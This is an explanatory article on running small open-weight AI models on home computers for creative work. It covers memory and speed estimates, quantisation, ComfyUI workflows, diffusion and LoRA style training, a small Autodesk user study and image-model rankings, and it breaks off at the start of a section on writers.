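# Small open AI models for creative workers, and whether they are an alternative to large proprietary systems

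## What is a small open model, and how does it run on your own computer?

A small open AI model is one that anyone can download and that a single personal computer can run at a usable speed. Some write and edit text; others make images, video, speech or music. The usual alternative is a proprietary system such as ChatGPT or Midjourney, which runs on its owner's servers and is available only through the owner's website, app or paid connection.

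Small open models have been in wide use since 2022. In August of that year, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that ran on a gaming graphics card. In 2023, Meta released its Llama language models, first to approved researchers and then to almost any business. Newer models have come from Mistral in France, Alibaba in China and Black Forest Labs in Germany, which several of Stable Diffusion's developers founded.

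The owner of a proprietary system can raise its price, ban a subject or withdraw a model, which worries some creative workers, meaning people who earn money from writing, images, design, film, music or performance. Mar Canet Sola and Varvara Guljajeva, who make interactive installations as a duo, base their argument for small open models on this worry in *Why Open Small AI Models Matter for Interactive Art* (2025). They define such models as "locally runnable models whose weights are openly redistributed under permissive licenses". A local model runs on the user's own machine and sends nothing to a provider. "Small" refers only to computing needs, and they accept that large proprietary models score higher on standard tests. Their work *Keep Smiling*, a mock job interview on the web, rates the visitor's smile with a model small enough to run inside the visitor's browser.

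### Parameters, training and running

A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The computer turns text or a picture into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and produces the next piece of a sentence or a slightly less noisy picture. A model's size is its number of parameters, and small models in late 2026 have from under a billion to a few tens of billions.

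Training sets a model's weights. A developer starts with random values, feeds in an enormous number of examples, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a large model, this takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and lasts weeks or months. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged and takes far less computing, so a novelist can run a small model on a laptop. Because the weights don't change, a local model does not learn from the chapter it has just read. It holds the chapter in temporary memory, which is cleared when the session closes.

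A user can make a lasting change to a model by training it further on a small set of chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a version that needs less computing power, trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged.

A text model produces one token, or word-piece, at a time; a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Most image models are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it from the whole picture step by step.

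### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of its licence or training data. An open-source model also comes with its code, enough information about the training data for someone else to rebuild the model, and a licence that allows any use. Most models that people call open are only open-weight.

Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 3 December 2026, is a typical small open language model. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download and modify the model and sell work made with it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). But Alibaba released the weights without the text, images and video used to train them, so users cannot find out whose work the model was trained on.

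Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between the two terms. Canet Sola and Guljajeva, for example, use "open source" for the whole field. Their definition calls for "permissive" licences, but their list of open models includes Stable Diffusion and Llama, whose licences forbid certain uses.

### How much memory a model takes

A model runs quickly only if its weights are in fast memory. On most desktop PCs that is graphics memory, the memory on the graphics card. Apple's computers and some newer Windows and Linux machines have one pool of memory that the main processor and graphics processor share.

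The space for the weights is simple to work out:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At that size, a model with 12 billion parameters takes 12 × 16 ÷ 8 = 24 GB, which fills the memory of the largest graphics card most gamers own. At 8 bits it takes 12 GB, and at 4 bits it takes 6 GB. Some open models are much larger. BLOOM, a 2022 language model that Canet Sola and Guljajeva list as open, has 176 billion parameters and would need 88 GB even at 4 bits.

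Storing each weight in fewer bits is called quantisation. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the weights have to be rounded. The usual methods limit the rounding error by splitting the weights into small groups, recording a scale for each group, and rounding every weight to the nearest step on its group's scale. They also give extra bits to the layers most sensitive to rounding, which is one reason real files are bigger than the formula predicts. The formula gives 17.5 GB for Qwen4-35B-A3B at 4 bits. *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised open models, lists 20.5 to 24.7 GB for the 4-bit files and 40.5 GB for the 8-bit one.

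A running model needs memory for working space in addition to its weights. ApX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, a hardware calculator's page for an earlier Alibaba model of the same size, lists a total of 20.8 GB at 4 bits: 17.7 GB for the weights, 0.63 GB for the model's record of the text so far (the KV cache), and 2.5 GB for the program and its scratch space. In this model, the KV cache grows by about 80 kilobytes with every word-piece. That is trivial for a short chat, but a 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 word-pieces, and holding all of it would add more than 10 GB.

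Quantising the weights doesn't reduce the memory that a session uses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes this problem in programming work with open models on a 32 GB Apple laptop that also had a browser and an editor open. A bigger model could seem to fit but leave too little memory for a long session. Some of a computer's memory is also unavailable to the model. ApX counts 27 GB as usable on a 36 GB Mac.

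Quantising a model to 8 bits usually reduces its quality only a little, although the storage format matters as well as the bit count. Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image-2.1 comes in two 8-bit files of almost equal size, and in tests for Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1*, pictures from one differed from the original model's nearly twice as much as pictures from the other. Four bits is a common compromise for home use. Quality suffers more at the lowest bit counts. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026), a blogger's account of ten days with a 27-billion-parameter model on a Mac Studio, covers the 1-bit version under the heading "brain damage, measured". Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, says that Alibaba's Qwen models get stuck in endless loops and make things up, most noticeably when a user shrinks them to fit a consumer graphics card. Ellis runs a small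 software firm and was judging code, so the complaint may apply only partly to prose.

### How fast it writes

For one person at one computer, the speed of a text model depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights. To produce each word-piece, the processor has to read every weight the model uses, and a modern chip does the arithmetic faster than memory can supply the numbers. So there is a ceiling:

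word-pieces per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per word-piece

At 4 bits, the 12-billion-parameter model takes up 6 GB. On a laptop whose memory delivers 150 GB a second, about the speed of Apple's M5 chip, it can produce at most 150 ÷ 6 = 25 word-pieces a second. That is about 19 English words, several times faster than people read. At 16 bits, the limit on the same laptop would be about 6 word-pieces a second. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, reads its own memory at 936 GB a second, so it could in principle run the 4-bit model at about 150 word-pieces a second.

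In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel (2025) calls it a "happy accident" that running a model for one user depends on memory bandwidth, because some fairly ordinary machines have plenty of it, such as those with Apple's M-series chips, Nvidia's DGX Spark and those with AMD's Strix Halo chips.

The arithmetic so far assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every word-piece. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights are divided into many blocks, called experts, and a small trained routing layer picks a few of them for each word-piece. The "35B-A3B" in Qwen4-35B-A3B stands for 35 billion parameters with about 3 billion active. At 4 bits, those 3 billion take up about 1.5 GB, so the 150 GB/s laptop could generate at most about 100 word-pieces a second, compared with about 9 for a dense model of 35 billion parameters.

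Real speeds are lower than the ceiling because the program has other work to do, but the advantage is large. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, a set of tests from the day after the model's release, reports 127 word-pieces a second on an RTX 3090 with a 23.7 GB model file. A dense model of that size could not exceed 40 on the same card.

This design reduces how much of the model the computer reads for each word-piece, but not how much it has to store, because the next word-piece may need different experts. A user can keep the experts in the computer's ordinary, slower memory and only the rest of the model on the graphics card. On the 3090, this cut graphics memory use from 22.3 to 3.5 GB and speed from 127 to 42 word-pieces a second. This makes old hardware useful. Bartlett (2026), in *GTX 1650 vs RTX 3060 on a 35B MoE*, got 20 word-pieces a second from the previous Qwen model of this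 size on a 4 GB card that sells used for about $60, in a machine with 32 GB of ordinary memory.

The model also has to read the prompt before it can reply, and writers will notice the delay when the prompt is long. Bartlett's old card read 66 word-pieces a second, so with a 5,000-word chapter the first word of a reply would take more than a minute and a half to appear. The wait would be about 17 seconds on the 12 GB RTX 3060 and under two seconds on the 3090.

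None of this applies directly to image generation. A diffusion model processes the whole image many times and does far more arithmetic per weight than a text model, so the graphics card's computing power limits its speed. Gaming graphics cards therefore outperform laptops by a wider margin than they do for text.

### What the user installs

Running a model at home takes three things: a model file, a program that runs it, and an interface to type or click in.

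Most model files come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The common format for text models is GGUF, which packs quantised weights into one or two files. Apple users can also use MLX, the format of Apple's own software. A model usually comes in several versions with different bit counts. For example, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, offers its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in five versions, from 4 to 8 bits. The parameter count in a model's name can be misleading. The 35 billion in Qwen4-35B-A3B excludes a lookup table of word pairs and triples with another 20 billion parameters. InsiderLLM found that a 4-bit version is therefore a 35 GB download, not the 20 GB its name suggests. The table can stay on the computer's solid-state drive with almost no loss of speed, and forcing it onto the graphics card made a small version of the model about sixty times slower.

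On a home computer, people usually run models with llama.cpp, Ollama or MLX. vLLM and SGLang do the same job on servers. Many people never use these programs directly, because desktop apps such as LM Studio, Jan and Unsloth Desktop combine the program with a chat window and a search box for models. The download page for Unsloth's *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF* has links that open the model in LM Studio or Jan.

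People who make images and video mostly use a different interface, ComfyUI. The user connects boxes on a canvas, such as one to load the model, one for the prompt and one for a reference picture, to make a workflow that others can reuse. ComfyUI is free software, with a desktop version for Windows and macOS. The home page of Comfy, the company behind it, *Professional Control of Visual AI*, shows Netflix, Nike and Ubisoft among its clients. Not every workflow runs entirely on the user's computer, because some boxes send work to paid services. According to Local Model Watch's *ComfyUI v0.47.0リリース* (2026), the version of 2 December added or updated boxes for several of these services, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the video generator Kling 4.0.

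The apps have made installation easy, but choosing what to run is harder. Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, says a newcomer has to work out which models fit the machine, which of those best balances speed and accuracy, which quantised version to take, and which program supports it. Even LM Studio, which Raffel considers friendly, presents a "dizzying array" of models. In Jain's experience, a set-up that worked for one model and program could not safely be copied to another. Much of that trouble came from making models operate other software, which writers can avoid if they only want to chat with a model.

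### What fits on which machine

Developers often release a model in several sizes for different machines. LM Studio's *Qwen3* lists memory requirements for one 2025 family that range from 2 GB to 134 GB. According to a rule of thumb for text models in Ganglani's *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (2026), 8 GB of graphics memory fits models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 24 GB fits 32 billion at 4 bits per parameter, and 70 billion needs 48 GB or more.

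A model of around 4 billion parameters is the realistic choice for an ordinary laptop. Hob Forge's *Qwen3.5-4B-Instruct*, for example, is packaged for small graphics cards and modest memory, and by the formula its weights take 2 GB at 4 bits. For images, gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs' open-weights image model FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a 5.6-billion-parameter model, 38 per cent smaller than its predecessor, that runs on 8 GB of graphics memory, makes 4K pictures and can follow up to ten reference images. Qwen-Image-2.1 is larger, combining a 7-billion-parameter image generator with an 8-billion-parameter model that interprets the prompt.

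| Machine | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 8 to 16 GB of memory | Qwen3.5-4B at 4 bits | Qwen-Image-2.1 at 4 bits, from 12 GB (Unsloth's estimate) |
| Laptop with 32 GB | A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 4 bits; Jain's laptop spilled over onto its disk | Qwen-Image-2.1 at 4 bits |
| Gaming card with 8 GB | Dense models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | FLUX 3 Image Klein |
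| Gaming card with 12 GB, plus 32 GB of ordinary memory | Qwen4-35B-A3B at 4 bits, partly in ordinary memory; InsiderLLM measured 34 word-pieces a second | FLUX 3 Image Klein; Qwen-Image-2.1 at 4 bits |
| Gaming card with 24 GB | Qwen4-35B-A3B at 4 bits, at 127 word-pieces a second; Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits | Both image models; Qwen-Image-2.1 also at 8 bits |
| Desktop with 128 GB of shared memory | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 4 bits | Both image models |

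Mixture-of-experts models matter most in the last row. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, according to its launch listing on hunted.space. Its weights need about 63 GB at 4 bits, which is far too much for any gaming card but fits easily on a 128 GB machine such as Nvidia's DGX Spark. That computer's memory delivers 273 GB a second, which limits this model to about 90 word-pieces a second. A dense model of 70 billion parameters would also fit, but could not exceed 8 word-pieces a second. A commenter on the listing still complained that the total size "kills it for local" and wanted a version with 35 to 40 billion parameters, roughly the size of the model Alibaba released in December.

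More parameters do not guarantee a better model, so the table does not rank models by quality. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Qwen4 release, gives scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Qwen4-35B-A3B got 25 points on the firm's general index. Three other models that fit a 24 GB card, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B, got 20 each. Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters, got 23, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna got 28.

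## What can a local model do for illustrators, designers and other visual artists?

A local image model lets an illustrator make changes at almost every stage between the prompt and the finished picture. The best paid services make better pictures from a prompt alone, and most people prefer those pictures in blind tests. A paid service is usually the better choice for someone who needs one convincing photograph of a perfume bottle on a beach, but the control a local model offers is more useful to an illustrator who needs thirty pictures with the same line, palette and main character.

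### From noise to a picture

Most image models work on a compressed version of the picture, in a "latent space", because this is more efficient, according to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*. Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model that runs well on older graphics cards, makes pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which comes to about 3.1 million numbers per picture. A small network called the autoencoder compresses these into a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four numbers in each, or 65,536 numbers, and can turn the grid back into pixels.

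To train the model, a developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it and mixes it with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The training program picks a number t at random between 0 and 1 and mixes that proportion of noise into a picture. At 0.1 the picture is slightly grainy, and at 1 only noise is left. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and estimates the difference between the noise and the picture. The program compares the estimate with the true difference and adjusts the network's weights. After a very large number of these steps, the network can make good estimates for pictures and captions that were not in the training data. Black Forest Labs uses this method, called flow matching, to train its FLUX models. Stable Diffusion XL uses an older formula based on the same idea.

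Making a new picture takes five steps:

1. A text encoder, which is itself a language model, turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The program fills the grid with random noise.
3. The network takes in the grid and the encoded prompt and predicts the difference between noise and picture.
4. The program moves the grid a little towards the picture: new grid = old grid − step size × predicted difference.
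5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no noise is left, and the autoencoder turns the grid into pixels.

With four equal rounds, the step size is 0.25. If one number in the grid starts at 1.2 and the network predicts a difference of 0.8, the number becomes 1.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.0. The network then makes a new prediction from the whole updated grid.

The network needs several rounds because pure noise fits every possible picture of "a fox in the snow" equally well, so its first prediction is close to an average of them all, which is a blur. After a small move the grid resembles some of those pictures more than others, and the next prediction is sharper. The early rounds therefore settle the composition and the late ones settle details such as fur.

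### The settings a user can change

Paid services hide most of these numbers, while a local program shows them. Guo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues at Autodesk, a design software company, had to decide which ones artists need when they built Atelier, an experimental image tool that runs on local models (*Protosampling*, 2026).

The program generates the starting noise from a number called the seed. The same seed, model, prompt and settings give the same picture, or very nearly the same one on a different computer. An illustrator can therefore keep the seed, change one word of the prompt and see what that word does. A new seed gives a new variation on the same prompt.

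More rounds of noise removal take longer and, up to a point, give a cleaner picture. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes two versions of the company's small open-weight model. The base version takes 50 rounds, while the distilled version has been trained further so that it needs only 16. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels the distilled version takes about 4 seconds on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, and 8.9 seconds on an RTX 4070. The base version takes 43.8 seconds on Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop.

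Prompt strength sets how closely the picture follows the text. In each round the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the gap between them:

prediction = without + s × (with − without)

At high values of s the picture follows the prompt closely but tends towards harsh contrast and garish colour. The user can also replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, a list of unwanted things, and the formula then pushes the picture away from them. At s = 1 the "without" terms cancel, so a negative prompt has no effect. The FLUX models that Guo and colleagues used run at this value, so the researchers had to add another technique, normalised attention guidance, to make negative prompts work.

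An artist can also start from a drawing instead of pure noise. The program mixes the drawing with some noise, say 60 per cent, and runs only the last 60 per cent of the process. The composition and main colours survive, and the model repaints the rest. At 20 per cent it would change little besides the texture, and at 90 per cent it would keep only a hint of the layout. ComfyUI calls this setting "denoise". Guo and colleagues thought the term too obscure for artists, so they replaced the setting with a slider for how much of the original to preserve.

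The user can mask one area, such as a badly drawn hand, and the model repaints only that. In each round the program restores the original outside the mask, so the new hand has to fit the arm. FLUX 3 Image Klein also accepts a box that confines an edit to one part of the picture. Compressing and decompressing a picture can slightly change pixels outside the edited area. Black Forest Labs corrects for this on its paid service, and a local user can do the same by pasting the repainted area onto the original file.

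### Guiding the picture with a sketch, a pose or a depth map

A composition is hard to describe precisely in words. "A woman leaning on a table, left arm raised" could describe hundreds of arrangements, and a ten-second sketch rules out most of them. ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala of Stanford University introduced in 2023, lets a sketch guide an image model.

ControlNet's inventors copied the part of an image model that analyses the noisy grid. They kept the original weights fixed and trained the copy on pairs of pictures and structure maps. The copy's output feeds into the original network through connecting layers whose weights start at zero, so at the start of training the combined system makes exactly the same pictures as the original model. Training then gradually adds the guidance without damaging the model.

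A structure map can be a line drawing, a stick figure that marks the joints of a body, or a grey picture in which brightness shows distance (a depth map). The artist can draw the map or have a program extract it from a photograph. A furniture designer could export a depth map from a plain 3D model of a chair and have the image model generate the chair with the same shape in oak and in steel.

The artist sets how strongly the map guides the image and for how long. Atelier applies a pose for the first 90 per cent of the process, a depth map for the first 70 per cent and line art for the first 40 per cent. These values suit the way a picture forms, from broad layout to fine detail. Line art fixes every edge, so dropping it early leaves the model free to finish hair and cloth. A pose constrains little, so it can apply almost to the end.

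Many models accept a reference picture as a guide to style, but it can conflict with a structure map. Guo and colleagues found that the FLUX tool for references copied composition as well as style, so the reference and the map could call for different compositions. They made a second version of the workflow in which a ByteDance model took only the style from one reference.

### Adding a style with LoRA

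These controls don't expand what the model can draw. An illustrator whose style is missing from the training data, or rare in it, has to train the model further. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021 for language models, makes this practical on a home computer.

The weights of a model sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W alone and adds a correction:

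new weights = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries, and the user chooses a rank of 16. B then has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, but B and A together have only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries, under 1 per cent as many as W.

This saving limits the correction to at most 16 independent changes to the model's behaviour at each matrix, because matrix A reduces 4,096 numbers to 16 before B expands them back to 4,096. That is often enough to push a model towards ink lines and a muted palette, since it can already draw people, houses and trees, but teaching a model a whole new language would take more.

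At the start of training B is all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before. The user can scale the finished add-on file up or down or leave it out. Several can run at once. Guo and colleagues give the example of one picture with a realism style at 30 per cent, a dreamlike style at 80 per cent and retro anime at 60 per cent. In the formula, that is:

W + 0.3 × B₁A₁ + 0.8 × B₂A₂ + 0.6 × B₃A₃

The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because each one scales only its own correction. Styles can still interfere with each other because they all change the same weights.

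People also use LoRA files for purposes other than style. Atelier has some that change the camera angle or the lighting, and one that lets the video model Wan 2.2 run in 4 rounds instead of 20. When Guo and colleagues used this last file to make still pictures but kept all 20 rounds, the quality was much higher.

A LoRA file works only with the model it was trained on, or a close relative, because it consists of corrections to that model's weight matrices. An illustrator who moves to a new generation of models has to train a new LoRA, so the scanned and captioned drawings stay useful longer than the file.

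### Training on forty drawings

An illustrator with 40 finished ink and watercolour drawings might want a personal model, trained on their own work and kept under their control. Preparing the training set is the slowest part. The illustrator scans the drawings, crops out signatures and writes a caption for each, such as "inkwash40, an old man feeding pigeons, side view". The first word is an invented label that the model learns to associate with the style.

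Whatever the captions leave out becomes part of the style stored in the file. If every drawing is on cream paper and no caption mentions it, the model will produce cream backgrounds, which the illustrator may want. But if 30 of the 40 drawings show people in profile and the captions don't say so, the model will draw nearly everyone in profile.

Black Forest Labs released the base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein for this purpose, and Ostris's AI Toolkit, a free training program, has supported it since the day of release. The generator has 5.6 billion weights. If LoRA at rank 16 adds the same proportion as in the example above, 0.78 per cent, the illustrator trains about 44 million. The usual method keeps four numbers in memory for each weight it trains: the weight itself, its latest adjustment signal and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that takes 0.7 GB, compared with about 90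 GB for training all 5.6 billion weights.

The fixed part of the model also has to be in memory, where it takes up 11.2 GB in its normal form or 5.6 GB at 8 bits. The intermediate results of each training step add several gigabytes. The text encoder doesn't have to stay in memory, because the program can encode all the captions first and then remove it. On these figures, a graphics card with 16 GB should be enough with the 8-bit version, and 24 GB would be comfortable.

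A training run of 2,000 steps uses each drawing 50 times. Each step takes roughly three times as much computing as one round of image generation, because the program also has to work backwards through the network. The DGX Spark takes 43.8 seconds for 50 rounds, or 0.88 seconds a round, so 2,000 training steps would take about an hour and a half. This estimate is based on published speeds and could be wrong by a factor of two.

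The program saves a copy of the file every few hundred steps, and the illustrator tests each copy on subjects that were not in the training set, such as a motorbike. An early copy usually draws the motorbike in a generic watercolour style. A copy that has trained for too long adds an old man with pigeons from the set, or repeats the composition of one drawing almost exactly. The best copy is usually from the middle of training, and if a copy is slightly overtrained, lowering its strength to 70 or 80 per cent can correct it. If no copy works, replacing weak or repetitive drawings generally helps more than training for longer.

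### Connecting the parts in ComfyUI

A simple ComfyUI workflow has seven boxes, or nodes. One loads the model, two encode the prompt and the negative prompt, and one creates the noisy grid. These feed the sampler, which removes the noise in rounds and has settings for the seed, the number of rounds and the prompt strength. The last two boxes decode the grid and save the picture. To use a style file, the illustrator inserts a LoRA box between the model and the sampler. A ControlNet box goes between the encoded prompt and the sampler.

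When the user makes a change, ComfyUI reruns only the boxes it affects. The user can save the whole arrangement as a file, and opening the file restores every setting. When a client orders the twentieth picture in a series, the illustrator then has a reliable record of how the first was made.

ComfyUI is also sometimes unreliable and hard to learn. Guo and colleagues, who built Atelier on top of it, report memory leaks and updates that break existing workflows, since volunteers write many of the boxes. One professional in their study, who had a background in software, had tried ComfyUI before and said, "I failed because it was too hard of a learning curve".

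Some manufacturers now do the set-up for the user. Black Forest Labs announced in *FLUX.2 is now on device* (2026) that new ASUS ProArt laptops would come with a 4-billion-parameter image model already installed in an app called MuseTree. The app needs no internet connection, and the company aims to produce a picture in under five seconds on 8 GB of graphics memory while other programs are running. The app is simple but lacks most of the control that ComfyUI offers.

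Ahmed Abuzuraiq and Philippe Pasquier write about artists who want more control, including over the model itself. In *Seizing the Means of Production* (2024), they describe how a visual artist can build a model, adapt one or explore a finished one. They argue that designing and altering models is a creative activity and should be studied as one. In *Explainability-in-Action* (2025), they present an add-on for ComfyUI that lets artists change the internal parts of a diffusion model and see how the picture changes. They suggest that artists can get to know a model by working with it for a long time, as they would with a physical material. The two papers argue for this approach and demonstrate tools, but they don't show how many working illustrators would want to use it.

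### What five professionals did with Atelier

Guo and colleagues watched professionals at work, but only five of them, for four hours each. The participants were between 29 and 31 and worked in set and costume design, cinematography, animation and digital product design. All had used generative AI before, and one was using ComfyUI. The researchers recruited them by email, partly from their own contacts, and gave each the equivalent of a $400 gift card. Each session began with an interview and ended with a survey. In the three and a half hours between, participants worked on their own projects while a researcher introduced the tools one by one.

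Atelier is a large canvas that shows imported and generated pictures side by side. It replaces ComfyUI's boxes with "easels" that have names such as Draw, Paint, Trace and Animate. Each easel hides a complete ComfyUI workflow behind a few sliders and slots for reference pictures. Trace, for example, takes a picture and two prompts, one describing the picture as it is and the other as it should be. The canvas records the settings and references that produced each picture, and the user can call them up again.

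The set designer developed pictures of a brick made of clothing scraps, and a cinematographer made shots of a man playing a guitar outside a casino. Most participants saw the results as material for thinking and pitching. The cinematographer wanted to show directors a specific vision of a scene to get hired, and another participant expected the pictures to make it easier to work with advertising clients, who like to see in advance how a shot will look. The set designer makes physical things and would use the pictures only to explain ideas to colleagues.

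In the survey, each participant rated Atelier and their current AI tools on the same questions. The largest difference was in malleability, or how far they could shape the result. Four of the five disagreed that their current tools offered it, and all five agreed that Atelier did. All five also rated Atelier higher for agency. The cinematographer contrasted it with Midjourney and Runway, saying "It's my creative workspace and not the AI's workspace". Every participant rated Atelier and their current tools the same for early-stage thinking, so the chat-style tools were already good enough for rough ideas.

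All five participants had trouble with prompts, and two asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for help writing them. Two participants liked the Trace easel best, while two others found it the hardest. The set designer also worried about losing the original idea, saying "it can be distracting because it can generate so much stuff".

The study can't show that local models are better than paid ones. Atelier's developers ran the sessions and say they weren't trying to measure its performance. Participants compared a canvas full of controls with chat boxes they remembered, and they might have liked the canvas just as much with a paid model behind it.

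The researchers built Atelier on local models because its controls need access to a model's inner workings, which open weights give and a typical paid API does not. These controls mix several styles at chosen strengths, restore negative prompts, inject extra noise to add detail, and combine structure maps with references. The researchers also wanted privacy, energy efficiency, a free choice of models and work that wasn't trapped inside one company's service. They ran Atelier on an RTX 4090 and an RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming cards of the last two generations. Even these could not hold all the models at once, and the constant swapping slowed the work. Atelier also came with style files that the researchers had chosen, so nobody in the study trained a model on their own drawings.

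### How the pictures compare with those from paid services

The best-known comparison of image models is a blind vote. On the website Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees two pictures without knowing which models made them, and picks one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the gap between two ratings has a meaning:

share of votes for the stronger model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

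On 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first in its Art category, with 1,422 points. The best open model was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, which is free and runs on a home computer. It scored 86 per cent of that total, or about 1,223 points. The percentage makes the two models seem closer than they are, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A gap of about 200 points means that voters would prefer OpenAI's picture roughly three times out of four.

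Paid models extended their lead over open-weight ones between December 2025 and June 2026. In mid-December, the best model on the overall list in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) was 112 points ahead of the best open-weight one, enough to win about 66 per cent of votes between the two. By 3 June, the gap on the same site's overall list, now called Arena (2026), was 180 points, enough to win 74 per cent. Ideogram's open-weight model still ranked ninth in June, ahead of paid models from Luma AI and Microsoft.

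IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, cautions that the votes reflect taste rather than tested ability, that scores from different lists are not comparable, and that a new model appears only after it has collected enough votes. That week, ByteDance's proprietary Seedream 5.5 entered the overall image list in 11th place with 1,296 points, the highest of any Chinese model.

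Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX 3 Image Klein came first in the company's internal evaluations, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1, the larger Krea 2 and two proprietary models, Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 [pro]. The comparison did not include OpenAI's or Google's best models, so it supports only the claim that Klein is among the strongest small open models. Klein scored 91 points higher than the company's previous 9-billion-parameter model at generating pictures from text and 70 points higher at editing, which means that people would choose Klein's picture over the older model's about 60 per cent of the time.

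| Model | Where it runs | What the comparisons show |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI's servers | First on Arena's Art list, 29 November 2026 |
| Seedream 5.5 | ByteDance's servers | 11th on Arena's overall list in late November |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Home computer; generator of 7 billion parameters | Best open model on Arena's Art list |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Home computer; generator of 5.6 billion parameters | First in Black Forest Labs' own test of open models |
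| Krea 2 | Home computer with a large graphics card; 12.9 billion parameters | Behind Klein in the same test; cannot edit pictures |

The benchmark in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which often comes up in this discussion, has little to do with illustration because the models answered questions about pictures and told stories based on them, but did not draw anything. On these visual tasks in October 2025, two proprietary models, OpenAI's o4-mini (59.5 out of 100) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (56.6), scored higher than the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B (48.4). Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

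### Which to use for which job

In blind votes, people choose the best single picture from a short prompt. The votes don't measure whether a model can keep a character the same over twenty pages, match an illustrator's own line or change one sleeve and leave the rest alone. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), written for Everypixel, a company that sells image generation, describes a test by thirteen production professionals that was closer to ordinary work. They liked GPT Image 2 for precise commercial pictures, although it was slow. They preferred FLUX.2 Klein, the forerunner of the small model in the table, for quick exploration, and Qwen Image 2, an earlier Qwen model, for controlled editing. Rebules reports that the choice among the leading models depends more on what has to happen to the picture next than on a general ranking.

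Paid services are the safer choice for text inside a picture, such as a shop sign or a book cover, and they are improving quickly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 91 points in text rendering over the model's predecessor, enough to win about 63 per cent of votes against it. A designer who works locally can instead generate the picture without lettering and add the text in a layout program, where it stays editable.

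Paid models also lead in editing images by instruction, such as "make the coat green". EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's GPT Image 2.x models ranked above China's best entry for both generation and editing on Design Arena, another ranking site. But local models are good enough for many edits, and a designer retouching images of an unreleased product may not be allowed to upload them.

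Keeping a character consistent across images is difficult with both local and proprietary models. Reference pictures help somewhat, but Guo and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem that often requires a specially trained LoRA file. They also describe a workaround for local users, who can turn a drawing of the character into a rough 3D model, rotate it, and use the new views as references.

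Control over style is the strongest reason to work locally. A paid service can imitate a reference picture, but the user can seldom see or adjust how. With open weights, an illustrator can train a model on their own drawings, set how strongly it applies their style, fix the seed, and get the same style next year from the same files. Anyone can also train on another person's drawings, and illustrators have good reason to object to that. For illustrators using their own work, the practical limit is the number of drawings. Forty good drawings of varied subjects can produce a usable style file by the end of the day, but a model trained on only eight will mostly reproduce those eight.

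## What can a local model do for writers?

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), the novelist and journalist Cory Doctorow describes trying to find a remark from a podcast without remembering which podcast it was. He downloaded Whisper, an open speech-recognition model from OpenAI, to his laptop and gave it the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to. While he did other work for an hour or two, Whisper produced a folder of "pretty reliable transcripts" without the laptop's fan coming on. He searched them, found the quotation and played the recording at that point to check it.

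Local models are most dependable in supporting jobs, such as transcription with Whisper, where the writer can check the result against a recording or a page. They are weaker at drafting prose.

### Transcription

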